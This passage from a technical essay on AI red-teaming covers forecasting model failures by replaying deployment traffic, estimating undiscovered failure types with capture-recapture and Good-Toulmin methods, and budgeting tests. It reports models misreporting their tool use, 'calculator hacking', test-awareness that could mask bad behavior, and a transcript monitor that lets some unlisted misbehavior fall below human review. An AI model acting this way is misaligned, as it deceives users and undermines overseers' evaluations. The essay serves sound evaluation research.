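| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

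Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted a large drop in calculator hacking (passing off browser calculations as searches), but the rate tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. Many rates barely change between models, so assuming no change is hard to beat. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat that assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. Replay was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

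Replay also beat the estimates from past failures in 6 of 9 categories. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmatory because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Extremism is the clearest example in this data of a region that testing missed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses about extremism when tested on OpenAI's collection of difficult past conversations, but the rate of such responses in live traffic rose about fivefold. Replay did predict an increase, but a much smaller one.

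In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI has since reported a median error of only 1.2 for its simulations. To get this figure, it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what had actually happened. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not how well it forecasts the behavior of a new model. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

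Another advantage of replay over purpose-built tests is that models rarely recognize it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional evaluations. Those evaluations would miss the failures of a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

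Agents are harder to replay because their tools change files and contact outside systems. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the time of the original task. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra also had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks where neither model showed such awareness. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

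Outside evaluators can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They found errors about 37 times as large for agentic behavior, such as claiming to work in the background, as for the other categories.

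OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Failures this rare can still matter. A single case may be severe, and if a service produces a billion responses a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million responses happens 100 times a week.

Traffic from the old model also can't show how people will use abilities that only the new model has. If a release adds a tool for making payments, the old conversations won't contain any payments made with it. Collecting more of these conversations doesn't help, so evaluators need tests written for the new tool.

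### Hiding a category from the test policy

A search that covers every category on its list may still be unable to find anything outside the list. Wei and colleagues, for example, score coverage by how many of their six threat categories a search activates, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the search can find threats in a seventh category.

An evaluator can estimate how the search would handle a seventh by pretending not to know one of the six:

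1. Choose a category in which the target model is known to fail.
2. Remove it from the policy's category list, starting examples, attacker instructions and any attacker training data.
3. Run the search with its usual budget.
4. Have a judge that still knows the category count the failures the search found there.
5. Repeat with other categories.

If the search finds many failures in a category only when someone has named it, it probably misses unnamed categories too.

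OpenAI ran a version of this check on a monitor, a model that reads transcripts of coding agents and rates misbehavior from 0 to 4 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI took real cases, removed each one's category from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. Of the cases originally rated 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but less than half still got a 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so the monitor would detect most serious cases of an unlisted kind, but more than half would not reach the usual review. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

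This kind of result is probably optimistic. Evaluators can hide only categories that somebody has already discovered, and those may be the easier ones to discover. Removing a category from the attacker model's instructions also doesn't remove it from the model's training data. A model trained on descriptions of prompt injection may try it even if the instructions don't mention it, but it has no descriptions of a truly new kind of failure to draw on.

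### Planting failures

An evaluator can create artificial failures instead of hiding real ones. They might fine-tune a copy of the target model to misbehave in 20 chosen situations, then have a team that doesn't know the situations test the copy. If the team finds 15 of the 20, its detection rate is 75%. If it also finds 30 natural failure types and detects those equally well, there are about 30/0.75 = 40 natural types, so it has missed about ten.

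The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that planted and natural failures are equally easy to find. If the search detects only 37.5% of natural failures, half its rate for planted ones, there are 80 types and it has missed 50. Finding all 20 planted failures would not prove that the search is thorough, because a search with an 86% detection rate would find all 20 about one time in 20.

OpenAI's tests of its monitor suggest that artificial cases can be much easier to catch than natural ones. The monitor caught 100% of the cases in one set of sabotage examples and 99.1% in another. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, it gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 real transcripts that people considered borderline, it did so only 69% of the time. Borderline cases are harder by definition, but many real failures are borderline, and people who plant failures tend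 to make them obvious.

A planted failure tests whether the search finds a failure that the evaluator already knows is there. A honeypot, such as the one OpenAI built from ExploitGym problems, instead tests the model by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

### Comparing the findings of two teams

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them, and checking how many of them turn up in a later catch. In red teaming, each failure type corresponds to an animal and each team's report to a catch.

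Suppose one team finds 40 failure types and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40 types, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the types that exist, its 30 types are 60% of 50. In general, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types each team found and m is the number in common. Together the teams have seen 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 types, which leaves about four unseen.

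This is reassuring only if one team's finding a type doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. Now suppose that both teams began with the same report of 20 past findings and reproduced all of them. The counts are the same, but they mean something else:

| Findings | First team | Second team | In common | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the shared report | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
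| Found independently | 20 | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 24 | 70 |

Outside the shared report, the first team found 20 types and the second found 10, with only 4 in common. That suggests 20 × 10 / 4 = 50 types beyond the 20 in the report, for a total of 70. By this estimate, the teams have missed about 24 types, rather than the four estimated originally. The new estimate is much less precise because it depends on an overlap of only four, but the original is too low because the shared report created most of the overlap.

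Epidemiologists compare lists of patients, such as hospital records and disease registers, to estimate how many cases appear on neither. But one service often refers its patients to another, which puts the same people on both lists. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes such people as "precaptured" and shows that standard models can then give seriously biased estimates. When one red team receives another's findings, those failures are precaptured in the same sense.

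Two lists alone can't show how much they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies based on health records, recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Merging two clearly dependent sources also helps. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combined all its administrative data into one source before comparing that source with others. Evaluators could likewise treat two teams that share findings as one and compare their combined findings with an outside team's.

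Statistical models of the dependence correct for it less reliably. In the simulations in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, one type of model fully corrected for referrals in a simple setting but gave estimates that were too low in the most complex setting.

The estimate can be far too low even when the teams work independently. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding each of a model's 40 easy failure types and a 5% chance of finding each of its 60 hard ones. Each team finds 31 types on average, with about 20 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of about 49 types when there are 100. Both teams mostly find the easy types, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

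The teams also need to test the same model version and sort failures into types the same way. If they describe the same failure differently and count it as two types, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

### Novelty curves

A novelty curve plots the number of distinct failure types found against the number of tests. If it is still climbing, the search is unfinished. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that few types remain or that the policy has stopped testing new regions. In the toy run, the curve could flatten after a few hundred tests in A even if no failure from C had been found.

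Evaluators can extend the curve with the Good–Toulmin formula. Let f₁ be the number of types seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and let r be the number of further tests divided by the number already run. The expected number of new types is

r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − r⁴ f₄ + …

Suppose that 1,000 tests have revealed 21 types, of which 12 appeared once, 5 twice, 3 three times and 1 four times. Another 1,000 tests (r = 1) should reveal about 12 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 9 new types. But for another 3,000 tests (r = 3), the formula gives 36 − 45 + 81 − 81 = −9, which is impossible. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) finds the formula close to the best available for r up to 1 but unusable well beyond that. Other estimators work for larger r, but without extra assumptions the largest reliable r grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

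Like Good–Turing estimation, the formula does not apply within an adaptive run. Eriksson's extension to batches may get around this, because it allows items within a batch to depend on one another as long as the batches are independent and limited in size. An evaluator could restart the adaptive search many times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs, and treat each run as a batch. The result would predict what more runs of the same search would find. It would not estimate how many failures exist in total, since it would leave out any in regions the search can never reach.

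Adaptive searches don't always narrow. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) describes a system that uses a model's earlier answers to write new questions. When its developers scaled up the number of questions on one benchmark, they found no evidence that the questions became less diverse. This result covers only the diversity of the questions, so an evaluator should also plot the types of failure they reveal.

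### Two proposals from 2026

Two recent papers use Good–Turing estimation to quantify what testing has missed. The technique infers the chance of finding something new from the number of types seen exactly once. Neither paper tested its method on language models.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, ask how much of a system's use falls in situations for which there is too little data. They divide use into states, such as combinations of an activity and a sensor position. If P(x) is the share of use in state x, N(x) is the number of observations there and τ is the minimum number that counts as enough, the blind-spot mass is

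B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states with N(x) < τ

If the three categories in the toy run are treated as states and each requires 100 tests, B and C fall short with 50 each. Together they make up 90% of use, so the blind-spot mass is 0.90, a useful warning that the 18% discovery rate doesn't provide.

But evaluators usually have to estimate P(x). Pal and colleagues assume that the observations are independent draws from real use, and they estimate each state's share of use by its share of the sample. A state that never appeared gets an estimated share of zero, so with τ = 1 the calculation always gives zero, no matter which states are missing. Pal and colleagues give the Good–Turing formula for this case but don't use it in their reported results.

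With τ = 5, Pal and colleagues found a blind-spot mass of about 95% in two very different datasets: 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions. They take the match as a sign that the problem is general. But blind-spot mass depends on how finely the states are divided. In a public dataset of physical activities, it rose as they went from 14 observed states to 44 and then 78. A high value means only that there is little evidence about whether the system fails in the blind-spot states.

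The definition of blind-spot mass still works under adaptive sampling, but this way of calculating it does not. In the toy run, B and C received 10% of the tests, so the calculation would give 0.10 instead of 0.90. The error is greatest when the policy neglects the most common kinds of use. To avoid it, an evaluator has to estimate P(x) from a separate random sample of use and use the test log only for N(x).

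The other proposal is a bound for deciding whether to release software. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the Good–Turing formula itself:

s / n

Here n is the number of independent user encounters during testing and s is the number of defects that appeared exactly once. The data now come from test users instead of a fuzzer, so they reflect how often people run into each bug. The estimate therefore gives more weight to a bug on the sign-in screen than to one in an obscure menu.

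The estimate s/n is an upper bound on the true probability only on average. The two researchers simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true value averaged 0.277, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. An evaluator with a single small test therefore has almost an even chance of getting a bound that is too low, and needs to add a margin for sampling error.

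The estimate also depends on what n counts. In the simulation, every encounter involves a defect. Suppose instead that 1,000 sessions with an AI model produce 40 failures, five of which are of types seen only once. Dividing five by the 40 failures estimates a 12.5% chance that the next failure is of a new type. Dividing five by the 1,000 sessions estimates a 0.5% chance that the next session reveals a new type of failure. The release question requires the second figure, which testers can calculate only if they also record the sessions without failures.

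The formula does not work with adaptive sampling, because follow-up tests make s too low. Public bug reports make s too high, because people often report a defect only once, no matter how many users encounter it. The researchers had no suitable real data and validated the method only on simulated populations. The estimate also applies only to the version that users tested, so a retrained model requires a new sample.

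### Tracing failures found after release

When users or monitors find a new failure in a released model, an evaluator can go back through the test records to learn why nobody found it earlier. There are three main possibilities:

- The tests could have reached the region but rarely went there.
- A test did reach it and the model failed, but the judge passed the response.
- No test could have reached it, for example because the test environment lacked a tool.

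Suppose a user of the toy system reports the failure in C. The log lists 50 tests in C, which had a 64% chance of finding the failure, so the miss was mostly bad luck and more tests in C would help. With 300 tests, the chance would have been 99.8%, and the evaluator should instead suspect that the judge misgraded responses or that the inputs don't resemble real use of C. The evaluator can regrade the old responses, now that the failure is known, to tell which explanation is right. If an adaptive policy chose the tests, the evaluator can also rerun the whole policy on the old model several times and count how often it finds the failure.

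Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is a real example. Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations through that model and found that their automated audit would have surfaced the problem before release. Sheahan and Carroll also found it at a similar rate using WildChat conversations, which are years older than the model. So ordinary questions were enough to trigger the failure, and the missing step was an open-ended search through the answers.

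A developer can know about a failure and later measure it poorly. Calculator hacking was on OpenAI's list by the time of GPT-5.4, but replay still underestimated its rate by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues call this case limited evidence that their audit is sensitive, since it involves only one, fairly common behavior. Tracing also covers only failures that someone eventually noticed. If a developer monitors a released model with the same graders it used for testing, neither record will include failures that those graders can't recognize.

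## How to split a test budget between known and unexplored risks

Most of these checks use tests that an evaluator could otherwise run on known weaknesses. Following past findings has benefits, which the evaluator should consider first when deciding how many tests to hold back.

### The case for following past findings

Failures cluster, so one failure is often a good guide to where others are. Walkinshaw and Minku (2018), in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, searched the histories of 100 software projects and found that, on average, the most frequently fixed 20% of files were involved in about 80% of bug fixes. The pattern can also last long enough for testers to use it. Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2004), in *Where the Bugs Are*, used data from earlier releases of an inventory system to predict which 20% of files would have the most faults in the next release. They did this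 for fifteen releases, covering more than four years of use, and describe the predictions as extremely accurate.

Walkinshaw and Minku still doubt that testers should concentrate on the most-fixed files. Most fixes changed several files, and when a fix included a file from the top 20%, usually fewer than half of the files it changed came from that group. They suspect that many of these files are changed often because they are connected to so much other code that repairs elsewhere require it, not because they are especially faulty. Someone evaluating an AI model could make a similar mistake by filing a failure under its symptom, such as leaked data, when the cause is that the model obeys instructions hidden in documents.

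In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters of failures in language models. They sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly each prompt made its request and how much authority it claimed. A cell counted as vulnerable if the most harmful response found there scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 cells they reached were vulnerable, and they formed one nearly continuous region. On GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 were vulnerable, but safe cells were scattered among them, so a failure in one cell was weaker evidence of failures in neighboring cells. GPT-5-Mini had no vulnerable cells.

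Known failures are also worth retesting after a repair, because a defense may leave the failure region in place. Google's OSS-Fuzz service checks that previously identified bugs no longer occur (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026, *Raise or Check?*). Munshi and colleagues tried three defenses that alter prompts before they reach Llama-3-8B, and the vulnerable regions persisted on the same grid.

Severe risks also need more tests than their share of use suggests. If a harm is tolerable only below 1 in 10,000 requests of some kind, the 3/p rule requires about 30,000 random tests with no failures for that kind of request alone. Following past results can also uncover serious failures. The search by Wei and colleagues found 47 validated vulnerabilities, 21 of which had expert ratings in the high-severity range.

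With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12 vulnerabilities, while prompts built at random from templates and short word sequences exposed 5. Munshi and colleagues report a larger gap on GPT-OSS-20B, where 15,000 random queries exposed 3 vulnerable cells and 15,000 guided queries exposed 146. But the random queries reached only 5 cells, 3 of which were vulnerable, about the same proportion as in the guided search. The random search seems to have done badly mainly because its prompts were so alike. Its result is therefore weak evidence against sampling at random from a broad reference distribution, though such a sample will still usually miss rare failures.

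A method that finds more failures per test can still find fewer overall. Kato and colleagues simulated extra fuzzing on days when a model predicted that new code had introduced a vulnerability. Finding each vulnerability took an average of 91.6 sessions when a simple regression set the amount of extra fuzzing, and 679.8 when the amount was random. But the random rule used 17 times as many sessions and found 278 of the 968 vulnerabilities, compared with 121 for the regression. The additional 157 took an average of more than 1,100 sessions each. Whether they were worth finding depends on how much harm they could do, which the number of sessions per vulnerability doesn't measure.

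### Five ways to keep exploring

| Practice | Error it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration floor | Missed regions, and distorted rates if the evaluator records selection probabilities | Categories that nobody has listed |
| Minimum tests per category | Missed regions | Regions too small for the minimum to hit |
| Separate budgets for discovery and measurement | Distorted rates, and narrow repairs if developers never see the measurement items | Rare failures |
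| Restarts without memory | Missed regions | Regions the search can't reach from any start |
| Revising the category list | Missed regions outside the list | Comparisons with results under the old list |

An exploration floor reserves a share of the test budget regardless of earlier findings, like the random share in epsilon-greedy. The more categories the floor has to cover, the fewer tests each one is guaranteed. Split evenly, a 15% floor on 1,000 tests guarantees 50 tests in each of three categories, but only 12 or 13 in each of twelve.

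A minimum number of tests per category avoids this dilution, but the total grows with the number of categories. About 150 random tests give a 95% chance of hitting a region that covers 2% of a category. Twelve categories would need 1,800 tests, nearly twice the 1,000 rounds that CART used in each run on established benchmarks. An evaluator with a smaller budget has to accept a lower chance of detection or look only for larger regions.

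Testing more broadly need not reduce the number of findings. Wei and colleagues' search found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories with a coverage requirement, and 44 in only two categories without it. The difference of three could easily be chance, but there is no sign that coverage reduced the total. However, their rule counts a category as covered only when the search finds a failure there, so a category in which the model is safe would never qualify. A minimum number of tests per category can be met whether or not the model fails, and the tests it passes are useful evidence too.

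With separate budgets, the evaluator can choose discovery tests by any policy but draws measurement tests at random from the reference distribution. If a measurement test reveals a new kind of failure, the evaluator can investigate it with discovery tests and leave the random sample unchanged. Separating the budgets is also the only one of the five practices that directly helps against narrow repairs, as long as developers see neither the measurement items nor the individual results.

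Restarts help when a search keeps building on its own early successes. Google Project Zero's *Mutational grammar fuzzing* (2026) describes the problem in fuzzers that alter saved inputs, where many saved inputs end up sharing long identical passages. The remedy combines fresh starts with a shared archive:

1. Start a fuzzer with no saved inputs and run it for a fixed time.
2. Exchange discoveries with a server that keeps the results of all earlier runs.
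3. Run for the same time again on the combined collection.
4. Upload anything new, shut the fuzzer down and return to step 1.

In week-long tests of an XML-processing library, two uninterrupted runs found 5 and 2 unique crashes. Runs with restarts found more crashes sooner. Switching to the combined collection after an hour worked better than after ten minutes, though Google Project Zero expects the best interval to depend on the program. The tests covered one program with very few runs, and several crashes can come from one bug.

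*Novelty Not Found* (2025) offers broader evidence for restarts, which increased average coverage across 15 programs and helped find more bugs. The paper explains this by "input shadowing", where a fuzzer discards an input that reaches no new code, even if a small change to that input would have triggered a bug. The discarded inputs depend on what the fuzzer happened to find first, so a fresh run keeps different inputs.

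An AI red team could copy this design by starting an attacker with its original weights, no seeds from past findings and no record of earlier results, then giving it the archive halfway through. No one has yet tested how much restarts alone would help with language models.

None of these measures covers a category that nobody has listed. Classifying the same tests in a second way can expose some gaps. Zhang and colleagues label each CART test by one of 12 risk categories and one of 9 capabilities, which gives 108 combinations. In their comparison on established benchmarks, the unchanged prompts exercised only three of the nine capabilities for all seven models. CART covered far more but recorded no tests of self-correction for Claude.

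Failures that fit no existing category are another reason to revise the list, whether they come from random tests or from users. Evaluators should then relabel the old tests under the new list. Otherwise, a new category will look untested even if earlier tests covered it.

### Moving 300 tests in the toy system

Suppose the toy evaluator first runs an equal number of tests in every category, then sends the rest to the category with the most failures, which will almost always be A. With 50 initial tests per category, this produces the earlier 900/50/50 split. With 200, it produces 600/200/200, which raises the floor from 15% to 60% of the budget.

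| Tests in A, B and C | Expected failures found | Chance of missing C's region | Standard error of weighted prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900, 50, 50 | 181.5 | 36% | 1.04 points |
| 800, 100, 100 | 163 | 13% | 0.74 points |
| 700, 150, 150 | 144.5 | 4.8% | 0.61 points |
| 600, 200, 200 | 126 | 1.8% | 0.54 points |
| 500, 250, 250 | 107.5 | 0.6% | 0.50 points |

Going from the first split to 600/200/200 lowers the expected number of failures from about 182 to 126, or by 31%. It also reduces the chance of missing C's region from 36% to under 2% and roughly halves the standard error. Each 100 tests taken from A lowers the expected number of failures by the same 18.5, but the benefit shrinks. The first 100 reduce the chance of missing the region by 23 percentage points, and the fourth 100 by only about one.

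The lost failures matter more when A's failures are more varied. If A's failures fall evenly into ten regions, 120 failures are almost certain to include all ten, so 60 more would add little. If they fall evenly into 100 regions, 120 failures would miss about 30 regions, and 180 would miss about 16. To decide how many tests to move, an evaluator can first check how often A's failures repeat a known cause.

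The gain also depends on the size of the region in C. If it covered 0.2% of the category instead of 2%, 200 tests would still miss it 67% of the time, compared with 90% for 50 tests.

The evaluator could instead use separate budgets, drawing 300 tests at random from all use and dividing the other 700 by the old 90/5/5 split. This would find about 137 failures, with about an 8% chance of missing C's region. The random sample alone estimates prevalence with a standard error of 1.0 points, no better than the original run after weighting. But that estimate remains valid even if an attacker model writes all of the other 700 tests, whereas the weighted estimates in the table require random inputs within each category.

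### What unbiased estimates cost in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long had this problem. It wants to audit the people who owe the most unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. It uses one budget to audit a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year for the estimate, and another for targeted audits that collect money. The random audits are expensive, and critics object that they burden people who have paid correctly.

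Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), works as follows:

1. Use past audits to predict the unpaid tax on each new return.
2. Convert the predictions to scores, with a setting that controls how strongly selection favors high predictions.
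3. Group returns with similar scores.
4. Pick a group with probability proportional to its average score, then pick a return at random within it.
5. After the audits, weight each result by the inverse of its return's chance of selection.

An optional minimum chance for every group acts as an exploration floor. It also keeps the weights from becoming very large.

They tested ABS on random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014, treating that sample as the whole population. Each simulated year, a policy chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the first two years used random selection. The table compares two versions of ABS with other policies:

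| Policy | Unpaid tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ABS, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

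The version of ABS with less spread, measured as the standard deviation across 20 repetitions, found about 7% less money than greedy selection. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be smaller. This version found more than three times as much money as random selection.

The larger drawback of ABS was its lower precision. Its estimates had a spread of 24.5%, compared with 14.7% for random selection, so the 600 ABS audits gave about as much information on the average as 216 random ones. The greedy and epsilon-greedy estimates vary less because they come from a model's predictions for every return, which draw on audits from all earlier years.

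For any single year, the biased estimates may be closer to the truth. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 25% for this version of ABS, 19% for greedy selection and 10% for epsilon-greedy. Unbiased estimates have an advantage over longer periods. If errors were independent from year to year, averaging seven years would reduce the ABS spread to about 9%, while a constant bias of 16.4% would remain. An agency also can't know the size of the bias without a random sample to compare against. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public uses.

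A developer choosing between two versions of a model might reasonably prefer the epsilon-greedy estimate, but a regulator tracking failure rates over several years has more reason to spend test budget on an unbiased one.

Giving uncertain cases a bonus can also misdirect tax audits. A policy similar to upper confidence bound (UCB) selected high-income returns more often than greedy selection did, without finding more money. Predictions for those returns had larger errors, which may reflect noise as well as a lack of data. In AI testing, a category with erratic grading could similarly receive extra tests.

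Henderson and colleagues point out that content moderators likewise want to remove the worst posts and estimate how common violations are. ABS would suit an AI evaluator who selects from a pool of stored conversations, but it does not fit free-form red teaming, which usually has no usable sampling weights.

### Severity, attackers and model updates

Greater severity justifies more tests, but not in proportion. Suppose each toy category is equally likely to contain an undiscovered region covering 2% of it, and that a failure in C would do ten times as much harm as one elsewhere. The expected harm from missing a region is its severity times 0.98^n, where n is the number of tests in that category. The best split makes this product equal in all three, which requires

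10 × 0.98^n_C = 0.98^n_A

and so n_C − n_A = ln 10 / −ln 0.98, or about 114. C should therefore get about 410 of the 1,000 tests and the others about 295 each. If the feared regions cover only 0.2% of a category, the difference grows to about 1,150 tests, so the entire budget should go to C.

Evaluators who apply such a rule need to keep severity separate from other measures. Zhang and colleagues calculate a risk score from severity (35%), how widely the harm could spread (25%), how reliably the failure recurs (20%) and the judge's confidence (20%), each on a five-point scale. A failure with the highest severity and spread scores 3.6 if it rarely recurs (1 out of 5) and the judge is only 40% confident. A mild failure (severity 2, spread 3) scores 3.45 if it always recurs and the judge is certain. Both fall in the second-highest priority band, although the rare one may deserve far more follow-up.

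Prevalence is much less useful when an adversary chooses the inputs. After the developer repairs A, only 1.2% of ordinary use ends in failure, but an attacker who finds C's region succeeds every time. The least-tested category then matters most. If an attacker could find a region like C's in any category, a 900/50/50 split leaves a 36% chance of missing the one the attacker uses, while an even split leaves about 0.1%. Both chances are higher if the region is very rare in ordinary use, so each category also needs its own budget for testing by skilled attackers.

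A predictable policy can also be exploited. Taxpayers who knew which returns the IRS never audits could move their evasion there. Henderson and colleagues leave deterrence out of their analysis, but it is a reason to choose some tests at random and to avoid announcing in advance which categories will get few tests.

When the target model is updated, old results may no longer apply. Suppose the developer repairs A halfway through the 900/50/50 run, after 450 tests in A have produced about 90 failures. The Beta rule estimates A's failure rate at 20%. Even if the model passes every later test, that estimate takes about 4,100 more tests in A to fall below 2%. Until then, the policy may keep testing a category that no longer fails. A failure rate pooled over the whole run also wouldn't describe either version of the model.

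A simple remedy is to start a new record for each version, repeat the minimum tests in every category, and keep the old failing prompts as regression tests. The minimum tests need repeating because updates can introduce failures. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz detected were recently introduced.

Software testers can concentrate on the code that changed. In the best prediction model that Kato and colleagues built, the most important signal was how much of the changed code the fuzzer had run. AI evaluators cannot narrow their tests this way, because further training can affect behavior far from its intended target. But they can borrow a method for finding when a failure began. OSS-Fuzz reruns a crashing input on a version midway between one that works and one that crashes, and keeps halving the interval. An evaluator with access to saved versions of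 a model could do the same, though each step would need several runs because a model's answers vary.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge an adaptive evaluation only with some record of how it chose its tests. Five items cover most of what the reader needs:

| Item | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The test policy, including who or what wrote the tests | Tell a discovery rate from an estimate of prevalence |
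| Each test's selection probability, where one exists | Reweight the results |
| Tests and failures in each category | See how much a clean result means |
| The order of tests, with the model version for each | Check whether the search narrowed, and separate results before and after an update |
| Which items came from earlier findings | Compare scores on old and new items |

Evaluators should record each test's selection probability when they choose the test, because it can be hard to reconstruct later. In CART, fixing the random number generator's seed makes the program's choices reproducible from the same history. With the policy, the seed and the full log, an outside reviewer could rerun the choices and estimate the probabilities by simulation. If a human red teamer chose the tests, the report should state that no probabilities exist.

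Publishing full prompts can help attackers, and developers can train on them. An evaluator can instead publish the policy, counts and labels, and give the prompts only to an outside reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues offer a useful model for the last item in the table. Each CART test is labeled as an unchanged benchmark prompt, an adaptation made during a scheduled benchmark round, a test that another strategy developed from a benchmark case, or a test generated without a benchmark case. The program bases these labels on its records of each test's source, so a heavily reworded benchmark case still counts as derived from the benchmark.

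Self-generated tests can still depend on past findings. CART gives its attacker recent results from the same category, so a self-generated test may closely follow a failure from a few rounds earlier. Recording which results the attacker was given would let a reader identify those tests too.
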